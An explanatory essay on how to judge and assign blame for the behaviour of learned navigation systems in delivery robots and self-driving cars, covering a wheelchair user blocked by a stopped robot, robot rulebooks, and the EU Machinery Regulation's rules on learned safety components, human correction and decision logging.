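Pavement robots can harm people even when they are stationary. In *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, describes crossing a road in Pittsburgh and finding a delivery robot stopped on the ramp up to the pavement. She was still in the road when the traffic lights changed. The robot's behaviour would have satisfied a rule against collisions, because stopping is usually the safest thing a slow robot can do. To avoid blocking her, the robot's model or reward would have needed to account for wheelchair users' need for the ramp to get off the road.

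Public descriptions suggest that these systems combine learning and planning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model that predicts how other road users will behave and generates paths for the car, along with checks on those paths. Raj and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, to their knowledge, most service robots still used classical navigation software because companies could test and debug it more easily. Neither account is detailed enough to show which component produced a particular manoeuvre.

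A record from public use can show how safe a whole system is, but not how much the navigation method contributed to that safety. Waymo's crash rate depends on its sensors, maps, choice of roads and maintenance, as well as on how the software picks a path. If the company replaced a learned component with a planner and improved its sensors in the same year, a fall in crashes wouldn't show which change had helped.

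Blame is just as hard to assign. A car might enter a construction closure because its map was out of date, because it misidentified the cones in its camera images, because its planner gave too little weight to the closure, or because its learned policy was trained on few closures. An observer at the roadside couldn't tell these causes apart. Investigators would need the car's internal records, or a test that repeats the situation with one component changed. Such a test was possible with Li and Okhrin's simulated cars, but it can't be done with the public record alone.

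Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* describes work published in February 2026 on rulebooks, which rank a robot's rules by importance. A rulebook would make part of an incident investigation easier, because investigators could check whether the robot had followed the ranking. Lawmakers could also set the top priorities and leave manufacturers to rank the rest. If the robot had followed the ranking but relied on a wrong prediction, investigators would still have to find out where the prediction came from.

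### European rules for learned safety functions

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, will set requirements for many mobile robots, though not for ordinary road cars, which have their own approval rules. Manufacturers will need an independent body to take part in assessing any safety component that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and performs a safety function, such as stopping the robot before it hits someone.

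The regulation also requires that the control systems of machines that have evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct these machines at any time to keep them safe. The machines must be able to record data about their safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must keep the data for a year so that authorities can check compliance. These records could help an investigator determine whether a machine made a wrong prediction or chose a poor action.

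These requirements depend on what a component does. Suppose a hospital robot chooses its routes with a learned policy, while a conventional laser scanner stops it whenever someone is too close. The special assessment for learned safety components may not apply, because the learned policy doesn't control the safety stop. If a neural network decides when to stop, the assessment probably applies. It is less clear how the wording applies to a network whose training ends before the robot is sold, since its behaviour no longer evolves.

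The regulation doesn't require planning or forbid reinforcement learning. It requires manufacturers to address not only collisions but also the psychological stress that working near a machine can cause. A manufacturer could therefore need evidence about how people feel around its robot, which a proof that the robot never touches them wouldn't provide.
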